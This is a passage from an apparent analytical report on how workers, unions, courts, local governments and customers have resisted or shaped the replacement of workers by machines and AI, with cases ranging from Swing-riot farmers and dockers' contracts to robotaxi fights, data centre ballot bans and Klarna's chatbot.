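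The farmers also had less to lose than the mill owners. Each parish had to support its own poor, and local ratepayers, including the farmers, paid for it. Suppose five farmers share the cost of relief equally. A machine saves each of them £20 in winter wages, but the labourers it displaces need £15 in relief. A farmer who mechanises alone pays only £3 of that, so he is £17 better off. If all five mechanise, each pays £15 and is only £5 better off, and a single fire could easily cost him more than that.

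As in the AI Layoff Trap, each farmer would have gained by breaking an agreement not to use machines, but the threat of arson made that dangerous. Collins reports that some parishes had already tried a gentler method, paying farmers a subsidy to thresh with the flail.

Farmers could not move their land, and tariffs protected them from much foreign grain, whereas the Yorkshire mills sold cloth in competitive markets, where giving up a machine could ruin the owner. Local sympathy also helped the farm labourers who broke machines. The first machine breakers in Kent could have been transported to a penal colony for seven years, but the magistrates gave them four days in jail, which encouraged others. Some small farmers who could not afford machines also supported the labourers.

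### Pacific dockers sell their work rules

The dockers' union on the American Pacific coast, now called the International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU), had won rules that limited how much cargo a crane could lift at once, set the size of work gangs and often made dockers handle the same cargo twice. In 1960 the union made a bargain with employers that removed many of these restrictions. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) gave employers the right to change working methods and use labour-saving devices, provided they kept to the contract's safety rules.

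In return, employers paid about $29 million into a fund over five and a half years. The fund covered early retirement, lump sums for older men and guaranteed weekly earnings if machines reduced the available work. Employers also promised not to lay off fully registered dockers, who had first claim on work. Casual workers and those with a lower grade of registration did not get these benefits.

Fully registered men kept their jobs, and trade grew so much in the 1960s that the earnings guarantee was hardly needed. The registered workforce shrank later, mainly through retirement, as shipping companies moved cargo into containers, which need far fewer people to load. By 1971 the union wanted control of container work, a full week's work or pay, and no further cuts in gang size. It struck for more than four months in 1971 and 1972, with a break that President Nixon imposed through the courts,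 and won guaranteed weekly pay.

The dockers still have such a guarantee. It covers registered workers who lose work because of technology and meet certain conditions, according to the Pacific Maritime Association's *PMA-ILWU Contract* (2025). The union also has the right to maintain and repair cargo-handling equipment, so some of the work that machines create goes to its members. The employers bargained for the right to introduce new technology from 2002 and automation from 2008. In return, the dockers got benefits including higher pay, workforce guarantees and a pension that will reach $113,000 a year for the longest-serving members in 2028, according to the association's *Contract Highlights*.

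The Pacific agreements sped up mechanisation and gave existing workers a share of the gains. This was a good outcome for a docker who was 55 in 1960, but it did little for young men who might otherwise have become dockers.

### The Atlantic and Gulf ports say no, for now

Dockers on the other coasts have resisted automation more firmly. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), closed about three dozen ports for three days in October 2024. The strike raised shipping prices and left cargo waiting at the docks. Employers agreed to a 62% pay rise over six years, but the two sides remained divided over automation, according to Maritime Professional's *U.S. Dockworkers Ratify New Six-year Contract* (2025). They settled that issue in January 2025, days before a second strike was due to start.

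The dockworkers' contract forbids fully automated terminals and equipment that works without any human involvement. It allows some machines that still need people, such as the semi-automated, rail-mounted cranes for stacking containers described in Husch Blackwell's *Strike Averted Longshoremen USMX Reach Tentative Agreement on All Terms* (2025). Employers can introduce such equipment only with guarantees for union jobs, according to the National Association of Manufacturers' *Dockworkers Ratify Labor Contract* (2025). The International Longshoremen's Association (2025) announced that nearly 99% of voting members approved the contract, which runs until 30 September 2030.

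The pay rise makes the next negotiation harder for the union. If employing a docker cost $100,000 a year in 2024 and the whole cost rises by 62%, it will reach $162,000 by 2030. A machine that only broke even in 2024 would then save $62,000 a year. Employers will want the ban removed much more in 2030 than in 2024, and the union will need at least as much power to keep it.

That power comes partly from geography. A container of shoes has to come through a port. A retailer can send it to a different one, but this helps less when a single contract covers the whole coast, because the neighbouring ports are on strike too. Diverting ships to the Pacific takes time and raises delivery costs.

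The government's attitude also mattered. President Biden could have asked a court to suspend the 2024 strike for 80 days, as Nixon did in 1971, but refused. Donald Trump publicly took the union's side on automation before returning to office. A president who wanted cheaper imports might act differently in 2030. Chirls, in *ILA members overwhelmingly approve new contract covering East, Gulf coast ports*, notes that the Pacific contract expires earlier, on 1 July 2028, and expects the eastern deal to influence those talks.

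### What Hollywood's writers won

Film and television writers were among the first workers to strike partly over generative AI. Their union, the Writers Guild of America, struck for 148 days in 2023. Actors joined the strike in July, which shut down most scripted American production. The writers' new contract does not ban AI, but it removes much of what a studio could save by using AI to write scripts.

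Under the contract, text from an AI system does not count as literary material or source material. If a studio generates a first draft and hires a writer to fix it, the studio must pay and credit the writer as if the AI draft did not exist. Without this rule, the studio could treat the job as a rewrite, which pays less than an original script and may give the writer a smaller share of the credit. The studio must also tell the writer which material came from AI. It cannot require writers to use AI tools, but they may choose to if the studio agrees.

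A separate part of the contract sets a minimum number of writers for many television series, from three for a short season to six for a season of 13 episodes or more. This limits how far a studio can shrink a writers' room by making each writer faster. A series written entirely by one person is exempt.

These terms protect writers only when a studio commissions a script, so they do little for writers when studios order fewer scripts. The guild counted 42% fewer television writing jobs in the 2023–24 season than in the season before. The strike and cuts in studio spending explain much of that fall, so it is not evidence of replacement by AI. The contract also left open whether studios may train AI on writers' work, and the guild reserved the right to argue that they may not. The contract expired on 1 May 2026, so writers had to bargain over AI again less than three years after their strike.

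### Whether a Chinese employer may dismiss someone because of AI

Chinese workers cannot form independent unions, but they can challenge a dismissal. Two recent cases tested whether replacing a worker with AI is a lawful reason for dismissal. Both depended on a clause in China's Labour Contract Law that lets an employer end a contract when a "major change in objective circumstances" makes it impossible to perform and the two sides can't agree on new terms.

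Beijing's labour authorities published the first case in December 2025. An employee named Liu had collected map data for a technology company since 2009. The company switched to automated AI collection, closed Liu's department and dismissed him. The arbitrators ruled the dismissal unlawful. They reasoned that a major change in circumstances had to be something like a natural disaster or a change in the law. The company had chosen to adopt AI, so it could not pass the risk of that choice to its employee.

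The second case, from Hangzhou, went to court. Zhou, who checked the output of AI models, earned 25,000 yuan a month. When his employer decided that AI could do the work, it offered him another post at 15,000 yuan. He refused and lost his job. The city's intermediate court upheld a ruling that the dismissal was unlawful and published the case in April 2026. The court found that adopting AI did not make the contract impossible to perform, and that a post with a 40% pay cut was not a reasonable alternative.

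These decisions are much narrower than the ban on replacing workers with AI that some news reports described. Authorities publish such cases as examples, but courts elsewhere in China don't have to follow them. The law also has a separate procedure for large layoffs that allows major technological innovation as a reason, so a company that could not lawfully dismiss one worker might be able to replace 50. To use it, an employer must plan to cut at least 20 people, or 10% of its staff, and must first try to change their contracts, consult the union or the staff, and report its plan to the labour authorities.

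The penalty is also modest. A lawful dismissal on the disputed ground generally costs one month's pay for each year of service, and an unlawful one costs twice that. An employee with five years' service who earns 20,000 yuan a month would receive 200,000 yuan instead of 100,000. If AI did the job for half the salary, the employer would recover the extra 100,000 yuan in ten months. An employee can ask for reinstatement instead of the money, but reinstatement is hard to enforce once the job no longer exists.

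Even so, the Chinese rulings give individual workers more than they would get in many other countries. Most American employers can dismiss people without giving a reason. In Britain, an employer that needs fewer people for a particular kind of work can lawfully make employees redundant if it follows a fair procedure.

### Office workers have less to bargain with

Workers have the best chance of delaying a machine when they control a bottleneck, their work can't be moved elsewhere and the government doesn't intervene against them. Dockers in the eastern United States had all three in 2024. The Swing rioters lacked the third because the government suppressed their riots, though it could not protect every barn.

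Most of the office workers whose jobs AI threatens have only the last of these advantages. Bookkeepers, programmers and customer service agents work over a network, so their employer can send the work to another city or country. Few of them could stop a business by walking out, though some could, such as the engineers who keep a bank's payment system running. Less than 2% of employees in American finance belong to a union, compared with about a tenth of all American employees.

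AI can also weaken a strike while it is happening. If customer service agents walk out and an AI system can handle 70% of their calls, the company loses only 30% of its service. It also learns how well it can manage without them. Dockers at a port with no automated cranes don't face this problem, which gives their union a good reason to resist the first ones.

Office workers could still organise, and the threat of losing their jobs might persuade more of them to. Hollywood's writers are office workers of a kind, and their union succeeded because it covered nearly all the industry's experienced writers. A union at one insurance company would have much less bargaining power, because customers could move to a rival.

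A strike cannot stop a new company from displacing workers it has never employed. Drivers' unions face this problem with robotaxi companies, so they have lobbied city councils and state legislatures instead.

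## Whether local opposition to robotaxis and data centres lasts

In 2026, drivers' unions helped keep robotaxis (self-driving taxis) off the streets of New York and Massachusetts, while the robotaxi company Waymo opened in several other American cities. These disputes are the clearest current test of local resistance to replacing workers with AI, because a robotaxi does nearly all of a driver's job and must do it on government-controlled streets.

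### New York, Massachusetts and Minneapolis

In January, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed letting cities such as Buffalo and Albany opt into driverless pilots. Each company would have paid $1 million to take part, and the plan excluded New York City. Hochul withdrew the proposal in February, before legislators had formally considered it. *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars* (Jefferson, 2026) attributes the withdrawal to an unusual alliance of labour unions, safety advocates and an Uber-backed drivers' guild. Waymo's permit to test cars in New York City with a person at the wheel has since expired, and no company may run a driverless service anywhere in the state.

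It seems premature to call Waymo's obstacles in New York City "structural, not temporary", as Popa (2026) does in *New York City has defeated Waymo*. Waymo spent only $1.1 million on lobbying the state in the first half of the year, according to Jefferson (2026), in *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year*. Uber and a group it funds spent over ten times as much on a campaign for cheaper car insurance, and got most of what they wanted. The two campaigns were on different subjects, so comparing them can't show that money decided either outcome. But Waymo has not given up. By September it was funding a new advocacy group whose advisers include a former head of the state's motor vehicle department.

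The Massachusetts governor's office had planned to permit robotaxi services in an economic development bill, but dropped the language in the spring after an official met labour leaders, including the App Drivers Union, which represents more than 70,000 gig workers (Wilkins (2026), *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*, summarising the Boston Globe's reporting). The union covers drivers across the state, which gives it the kind of industry-wide reach that helped Hollywood's writers. Drivers were still campaigning in October, when several groups warned a committee in Cambridge about the economic and safety risks (Petersen (2026), *Drivers' unions rally against Waymo*).

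The Minneapolis city council went further and on 1 October approved an ordinance that would have required a licensed human monitor, paid at least the minimum wage, in every robotaxi from October 2027. The monitor would have had immediate access to the steering, brakes and accelerator (Rogelberg, 2026, *Minneapolis is pushing for drivers to sit behind the wheel of Waymos*). Mayor Jacob Frey explained his veto the next day (Longworth, 2026, *Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto*). On 15 October the council voted 7–5 in favour of overriding him, short of the nine votes it needed (CBS News, *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance*).

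Frey and Waymo both described the rule as a ban in disguise, and the cost of monitoring supports that description. At $16 an hour, monitoring a car that runs 16 hours a day would cost about $93,000 a year. Under the break-even formula, full-time supervision leaves no saving. The rule would probably have protected drivers by keeping Waymo away, and created few monitoring jobs.

### Blocking a law is easier than passing one

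The opponents who won in 2026 only had to stop a change in the law. New York already banned driverless services, so the ban stayed in place when Hochul withdrew her plan. Massachusetts drivers also only had to keep a provision out of a bill.

Minnesota has no state law on self-driving cars, so opponents in Minneapolis had to pass a city rule. A majority of the council voted for one, but the mayor vetoed it and the council failed to override him. Legislators in both parties had agreed in the spring that the state needed a law, but not on what it should contain, and it is unclear whether a city may regulate the cars by itself (MPR News, *Waymo robotaxi regulation up for Minneapolis City Council vote*, 2026). The rule's supporters on the council plan to try again, and neighbouring St Paul has asked its planning commission to study possible safeguards, including protections for workers (MPR News,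 *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules*, 2026).

| Place | Starting point | What opponents needed | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Driverless services prohibited | To stop a proposal | Still prohibited |
| Massachusetts | No clear permission for driverless services | To stop a proposal | Still no permission |
| Minneapolis | No state law | To pass a rule over a veto | No rule, and no paid rides yet |

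The same difference could make early opposition last longer than late opposition. Once a service has opened, a politician who wants to remove it has to take it away from the people who use it. New Yorkers who have never used a robotaxi in their own city are unlikely to campaign for one, much as New Jersey residents seem content not to pump their own petrol.

### Where Waymo expanded

Popa reports that by June Waymo was providing more than 500,000 paid rides a week in ten American cities. If a full-time driver completes 80 rides a week, 500,000 rides would take 6,250 drivers, though some passengers would otherwise have driven themselves or stayed at home. In September Waymo began opening its service in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*).

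Anyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa could book a Waymo ride from 14 October, according to the company's *From the road* (2026). Later that month, Waymo announced nearly 250 more square miles of coverage in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Counts of its operating areas in November range from 13 to 15.

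Waymo's fleet grew from about 700 cars in early 2025 to about 4,000 in September 2026, so local opposition has not stopped the company. It may not have slowed national growth much either. If Waymo can build only a limited number of cars each year, it can send the cars that New York refuses to Tampa. New York's drivers would still be better off, because they wouldn't have to compete with those cars for passengers.

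Robotaxis still made up only less than 1% of the American rideshare market in 2025, and Rogelberg cites a Goldman Sachs forecast of about 8% by 2030. So far, opponents have faced a company that could expand in many other places. They may find it harder to keep robotaxis out once the largest cities that refuse them are the most valuable markets left.

### Safety objections and job objections

Drivers' unions usually argue that robotaxis are dangerous as well as a threat to jobs. People worried about crashes should eventually accept the cars if they crash less than human drivers do, but that improvement would also make the cars a more serious threat to drivers' jobs.

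California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November for safety reasons, after three had entered a closed construction area on Route 101. Another had tried to pass a Highway Patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides after California DMV says the robotaxis*). The DMV had already imposed a restriction after similar incidents in May, and it called the repeated entries into construction zones an imminent hazard. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that the restriction will last until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem.

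The order applied only in California, but Waymo chose to stop freeway rides everywhere. It had offered them in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Rides on ordinary streets continued in all its markets. Waymo's cars share the same software, so a fault found in California also affects its cars in Phoenix, and a serious crash in Arizona would have been much harder to excuse after California's warning. One state's safety finding therefore slowed deployment in three others, the reverse of leakage. A rule to protect jobs would not spread this way. If Minneapolis required human monitors in robotaxis, Waymo would have no reason to add them to its cars in Phoenix.

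The safety evidence on ordinary streets mostly favours robotaxis. In July, a Hunter College research group reported that Waymo's cars were less safe than New York's taxis and rideshare cars, then retracted the report after Waymo pointed out errors. The corrected version found 62% fewer crashes with injuries and 87% fewer with serious injuries or deaths, according to Nessen (2026), in *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report*. Waymo's record comes from other cities because it has never run a driverless service in New York, and it might do worse in New York's traffic and snow. Federal investigators are also examining a crash in which a Waymo car hit a child near a Californian school, and the company admits that its cars repeatedly failed to stop for school buses in Austin.

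If the corrected figures held in New York, the city would have some avoidable injuries each year it went without robotaxis. But safety figures don't address the objection that robotaxis will take jobs. Bhairavi Desai, who leads the New York Taxi Workers Alliance, told Nessen that they threaten "the idea of this job at all". Concern about jobs was also the main reason for the Minneapolis rule. Robin Wonsley, a council member, argued for the rule by pointing to automation's record of displacing workers.

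Drivers may still need the safety argument, because it attracts people who don't drive for a living. In a February Pew Research Center poll, 71% of Americans said they would be at least somewhat uncomfortable riding in a self-driving car. If that figure falls as more people try one, drivers could lose many of their allies. Another bad failure would help the drivers. Transport officials in San Diego asked for more local control after the freeway ban and an incident at a trolley station. Waymo had opened to everyone there only a month before the request (Murga, 2026, *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*).

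### The data centre votes

Opposition to data centres has spread much further than opposition to robotaxis. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on restricting data centre construction, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost all but one. Ruddock (2026) puts the number of states at 13 in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*.

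Ohio had 21 of the measures. Voters in Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and Granville, Urbana, Piqua and others banned data centres outright (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). A large AI campus can use a gigawatt, 40 times the 25-megawatt limit. Several of the measures won more than 70% of the vote.

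The voters' reasons had little to do with replacing workers. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) points to anger over utility costs and pollution, and Trapnell adds water use, noise and land use. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) also mentions a wish for local control. Even someone who likes AI has reason not to want a data centre nearby, especially as states have given these projects large tax breaks for very few permanent jobs.

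These votes restrict where companies can put computing capacity, but employers can still use capacity located elsewhere. An insurance office in Urbana can still replace its clerks with an AI system that runs in Virginia. The votes could slow replacement indirectly if they made computing scarce. In the earlier example, $15,000 of the AI system's $55,000 annual cost might be computing. If bans forced developers onto more expensive sites and raised that part by 10%, the employer would pay $1,500 more and still save $8,090 by replacing the employee. The saving would disappear only if computing cost 64% more. A shortage that large would also affect the development of new models.

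Forty towns can't cause such a shortage, because a developer can usually find another town. State-wide bans would matter more. Ruddock reports that Georgia's governor-elect, Keisha Lance Bottoms, and Maine's, Hannah Pingree, have both called for a pause in construction. Georgia has attracted so many data centres that a pause there would affect much more capacity than the Ohio bans. But a campaign promise may not become law, and most of these proposed pauses would last only until the state wrote permanent rules.

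The local bans may last longer. Several Ohio towns put theirs in the city charter, which the council cannot change without another vote of the residents. The objections are also unlikely to fade as the technology improves, because a better AI model does not make a data centre's cooling system quieter. Cheaper electricity or a large payment to each household might change more minds.

### How competition between towns weakened the guilds

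A town that refuses a machine can lose the work to a town that accepts it. In *Spatial Competition, Innovation and Institutions*, Klaus Desmet, Avner Greif and Stephen Parente (2020) use this kind of competition between towns to help explain why England industrialised almost two centuries before China. They criticise a common explanation among economists, that a new machine needs a large enough market to repay its fixed cost. China had large markets too, they argue, and this explanation ignores the craftsmen who fought the machines.

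In this theory, how much a guild gains from blocking a machine depends on how strongly the places that different guilds control compete with each other. A guild with no nearby competitor can keep a machine out and protect its members' earnings. If a neighbouring town sells the same goods, the guild's members may lose their customers whether or not they admit the machine, so blocking it gains them little.

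Distance can protect a guild that bans a machine. Suppose the machine cuts the cost of making a bolt of cloth by £2, and moving the bolt costs 5p a mile. The guild is safe from competition from any town more than 40 miles away, because transport uses up the saving. If a canal cuts the transport cost to 1p a mile, the guild is exposed to competition from every town within 200 miles. A guild that controlled all of those towns could still hold out, much as the dockers' union can with its coast-wide contract.

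When Desmet and colleagues fitted their model to historical data on competition between cities, it correctly predicted when England and China industrialised. This gives their theory some support, but two countries are a small test, and the two differed in many other ways. The decline of the Essex woollen districts also fits the theory.

Local resistance has worked for drivers mainly because a taxi ride has to be provided where the passenger is. Most AI services can be supplied remotely, so a town that tried to protect its bookkeepers would face competition from anywhere with an internet connection. The drivers' success is therefore a poor guide to how well local resistance would work for office staff.

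Even in driving, some of the remaining work can move abroad. Remote workers sometimes advise Waymo's cars in confusing situations, and the company told the US Senate in February 2026 that some of these workers are in the Philippines. A city that admits robotaxis could therefore lose driving jobs without gaining many of the new ones.

### When states overrule cities

States can end a local refusal through pre-emption, even without competition. In 2017 Texas barred its cities from regulating self-driving vehicles, and Florida has a similar law. Waymo operates in Austin and San Antonio in Texas, and in Miami, Orlando and Tampa in Florida. Warm weather may have attracted the company as much as the law did, but none of these cities could have passed an ordinance like Minneapolis's.

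California also leaves the decision to state agencies. In August 2023, its Public Utilities Commission let Waymo and a rival, Cruise, charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at all hours. City officials objected, warning of safety problems, but had no power to act on them. Less than three months later, the state DMV suspended Cruise's permits after one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian.

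Frey gave the risk of pre-emption as a reason for his veto, and his spokesperson called the monitor rule "a bait for the state to come in and pre-empt us". A city that adopts a strict rule may provoke state legislators into removing its power to make any rule, including a sensible one about where the cars can stop. A state can also keep driverless taxis out of a city that wants them. In New York, Buffalo could not admit them today even if its residents were in favour.

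### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress and the White House have tried several times since 2025 to limit state laws on AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state and local AI laws, as part of a large tax bill. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to one.

President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the order, he also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws, and called for a federal law that would override state AI laws but generally leave data centre infrastructure and a state's own use of AI to the states. Such a law would therefore leave most of the data centre bans and New York's protection for public employees in place.

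In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to do this. Colorado had already replaced its act with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits against the original from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. This suggests that the threat of a federal override can lead a state to change its law even without a win in court. But businesses had been lobbying against the original law since 2024, so the lawsuits may not have been decisive.

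The proposals in Congress have become narrower. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). The draft covered laws on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from placing new obligations on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan proposed a further change to let states keep any law more protective than the federal one.

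None of this had become law by the end of November. The FRONTIER Act will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it, and Democrats will control both houses from then. A new version is likely, but it would probably do little to speed up the replacement of workers. The current bill explicitly preserves state rules for the companies and people who use AI, so Illinois could still require a human therapist and a state could charge employers for the jobs they cut. A court might draw the line between a developer and a user differently, particularly when one company is both, as Waymo is.

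Congress could pass a separate law on robotaxis. In 2017 the House passed a bill that would have barred states from regulating the design and performance of self-driving cars, but the Senate never passed it. A similar law could override a rule requiring a person in the car, and would threaten New York drivers' jobs more than anything in the FRONTIER Act.

### Which work a town or state can protect

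The more a job depends on being in a particular place, the more a local government can do to keep a person in it.

| Work | Where the AI system can be | What a local rule can do |
|---|---|---|
| Driving passengers | On local streets | Keep the driver, if no higher government objects |
| Processing forms for a city or state | Anywhere | Keep the employee, because the government is the employer |
| Therapy or legal advice | Anywhere | Stop companies from selling an AI substitute to residents, who can still use a general chatbot |
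| Bookkeeping or customer service for a national company | Anywhere | Delay the loss of local posts until the company moves or replaces them |

States have some power over software that runs elsewhere, because the customers it serves are still in the state. A state tax on replacing customer service agents gives employers a reason to move the agents elsewhere first. If the state instead required companies to let its residents speak to a person, companies could not avoid the rule by moving their agents. A company with 2,000 agents and 5% of its customers in that state might have to keep about 100 agents.

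But those agents could work anywhere, so the 100 jobs the rule would protect from AI might all be outside the state that passed it.

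## Whether bad publicity restrains employers

Even without a law, customers can make replacing workers expensive by taking their business elsewhere. Bad publicity can also drive away staff, worry investors and attract politicians' attention. Employers weigh these costs against the savings from replacing workers, so the costs restrain them only if they are large or long-lasting.

Suppose a company with $100 million in sales replaces 50 employees and saves $9,590 a year on each, as in the earlier example. It makes 30 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales. A boycott that cut sales by 1.6% for a year would wipe out the total saving of $479,500. A three-month boycott would have to be four times as large to have the same effect. If the AI system cost $5,000 a year for each job instead of $55,000, the company could lose almost 10% of its sales for a year before the saving was gone.

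Resignations can add to the cost of layoffs. In *Keeping Your Headcount When All About You Are Losing Theirs* (2008), Trevor and Nyberg found that laying off 1% of a workforce was associated with a 31% rise in voluntary departures. That is a serious problem for a firm that needs its remaining staff, but some firms that use AI want people to leave.

### Klarna's return to human agents

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, announced in early 2024 that a chatbot was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service agents. These agents worked for outside suppliers. Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said in CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers* that the company had needed about 3,000 of them and now needed a little over 2,000.

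The move drew criticism, and complaints about the service followed, according to Quartz's *Klarna credits AI for revenue boost as its growth surges*. In May 2025 Siemiatkowski said that Klarna had given too much weight to cost and ended up with "lower quality". He promised that customers would always be able to reach a person.

The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025) reported that Klarna had only two of the new agents at work, although many news outlets treated the hiring as a retreat from AI. The two were part of a pilot in which people choose their own hours, and Klarna hoped agents like them would eventually replace its outsourced ones. Otherwise, the company was still not replacing employees who left, a spokesperson told Ivanova (*As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, 2025). The promise that customers could reach a human wasn't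 entirely new either, since Siemiatkowski had told CBS News in 2024 that they should have that option.

Klarna's own workforce kept shrinking. It had 5,527 full-time employees at the end of 2022 and 3,422 two years later, according to the share prospectus summarised by Banking Dive. Klarna (2026) reported a 49% fall from 2022 to the end of 2025, which implies that about 2,800 people remained. Fortune (2026) reported that Siemiatkowski expects to have fewer than 2,000 by 2030 without layoffs, because about 20% leave each year. At that rate, 3,000 people would become 1,920 in two years with no hiring, so Klarna could recruit some staff and still meet his forecast.

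He also denied that the chatbot was losing work. It was handling about 1.3 million requests a month, work that used to take 800 people, according to OODAloop. But Klarna did change how it talked about the chatbot. It now describes help from a person as a "VIP experience", Customer Experience Dive reports. It has also deleted the 2024 press release about the 700 agents, according to CX Foundation (2026).

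Klarna may be spending a little more on human help. Its second-quarter customer service and operations costs were $58 million, up 14% from a year earlier (Klarna, 2026). The number of active consumers rose by only 8%, but their purchases through Klarna rose by 18%, so the extra cost could reflect more business.

Poor service explains Klarna's partial reversal better than public anger does. Siemiatkowski mentioned the brand, but he mainly blamed quality. The number of active consumers also grew by 28% during 2025, and a boycott large enough to worry the company would probably have shown up in that figure.

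### Duolingo's change of wording

Duolingo, which makes a language-learning app, is a clearer case of customers objecting to the replacement itself. In April 2025 its chief executive, Luis von Ahn, published a memo declaring the company "AI-first". Duolingo would gradually stop using contractors for work that AI could do, and teams could hire only if they could not automate more of their work.

People filled the comments on Duolingo's social media accounts with complaints, and some said they had deleted the app. In May the company temporarily removed its posts from TikTok and Instagram. Von Ahn then wrote that he did not see AI as replacing employees and that Duolingo was hiring as fast as before, but he did not withdraw the policy on contractors. In August he told the New York Times that Duolingo had never laid off a full-time employee, which was also true before the backlash.

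The number of daily users rose 40% in the second quarter, at the bottom of the company's forecast of 40% to 45%, and von Ahn attributed the low result to the backlash against his remarks about AI. The company had 47.7 million daily users, about 900,000 (less than 2%) fewer than the middle of the forecast implied. Most users don't pay, and quarterly revenue still rose 41%, beating the company's forecast.

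Growth in daily users slowed further, to 30% by the end of 2025. Lasting damage from the backlash may explain some of the slowdown, but Duolingo also toned down the provocative social media posts that had brought in many of its users, and growth usually slows as an app gets bigger. The memo did the company some harm, but nobody has shown that the protests saved any contractor's work.

### Why some firms brought people back

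In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice system. The union challenged the decision at the national workplace tribunal, arguing that calls were rising and that managers were having to answer phones. In August the bank apologised, admitted that the jobs were not redundant and reversed the cuts. The publicity probably embarrassed the bank, but the union also had evidence that the bank still needed the workers.

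IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* (2026) likewise attributes Ford's rehiring to AI that did not deliver what the company expected. Ivanova recounts that McDonald's ended a three-year trial of AI drive-through ordering after mistakes that included an order for 260 Chicken McNuggets.

The cause of a reversal affects how long it lasts. If a firm rehires workers because its AI system gives bad answers, it may replace them again a year later, once the system improves. A moral objection to replacing workers would still apply if the technology improved, but Duolingo, which faced the strongest objection of this kind, mostly responded by changing its wording.

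### What customers say and what they do

In a Gartner survey of 5,728 customers, published in 2024, 64% preferred that companies not use AI for customer service, and 53% said they would consider switching to a competitor over it. But customers who say they would consider switching may not do it, and they may have been thinking of the poor chatbots of the time.

A field experiment gives better evidence of behaviour. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Luo, Tong and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to sales calls from people or from a chatbot. The chatbot sold as much as skilled human staff when it did not say it was a chatbot, but purchases fell by about 80% when it said so at the start of the call. So customers may avoid a machine even when it does the job well, though people have become much more familiar with AI since 2019.

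This was an objection to dealing with a machine, and a firm can avoid it by keeping people in customer-facing jobs and automating the back office. That would shift automation to other jobs without necessarily reducing it. Disapproval of the job losses themselves would be harder to avoid. In *Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement* (2019), Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni found that people would rather see other workers replaced by humans than by robots. When they imagined losing their own jobs, the preference reversed, partly because being outperformed by another person hurt their self-worth more. Neither experiment measured whether people stop buying from a company that has dismissed its staff, so the size of any such boycott remains uncertain.

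### Why firms exaggerate AI's role, or hide it

Investors may reward a layoff announcement that angers customers. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut its staff from about 10,000 to fewer than 6,000 and attributed the decision to AI. Its shares rose by as much as 24% in after-hours trading. But Block published its results and a higher profit forecast at the same time, so the effect of the layoffs on the share price can't be isolated. Block had fewer than 4,000 employees at the end of 2019, so it may have been undoing excessive hiring.

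A broader comparison suggests that investors are more sceptical. Goldman Sachs analysts found in late 2025 that shares had recently fallen by an average of 2% after companies announced layoffs, and by more when the company cited restructuring. Firms that cut jobs are often in trouble for other reasons, so this is not a controlled test of AI layoffs.

Executives still have a motive to mention AI, because greater efficiency sounds better than overhiring or weak sales. In a survey of 1,000 American hiring managers by the website Resume.org, 59% said they emphasised AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because people received it better than financial trouble. In January 2026 Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, also suspected that companies were citing AI to make layoffs look better.

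Klarna's accounts show how easy it is to give AI too much credit. The company told prospective shareholders that it was using AI to reduce its headcount. But as Fintech Takes points out, its customer service and operations costs had already fallen 16%, from $287 million in 2022 to $240 million in 2023, before it launched its AI chatbot. They fell another 15%, to $203 million, in 2024, the year of the launch.

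A firm that worries more about workers, customers or politicians has a reason to do the opposite. In October 2025 the New York Times reported on internal Amazon documents which projected that robots could let the company avoid more than 600,000 hires by 2033. The documents also discussed replacing the words "automation" and "AI" with terms such as "advanced technology", and improving Amazon's image through local parades and toy drives. Amazon replied that the documents were incomplete and did not represent its overall hiring plans. If the report is right, planners expected bad publicity and prepared to manage it while going ahead with the robots.

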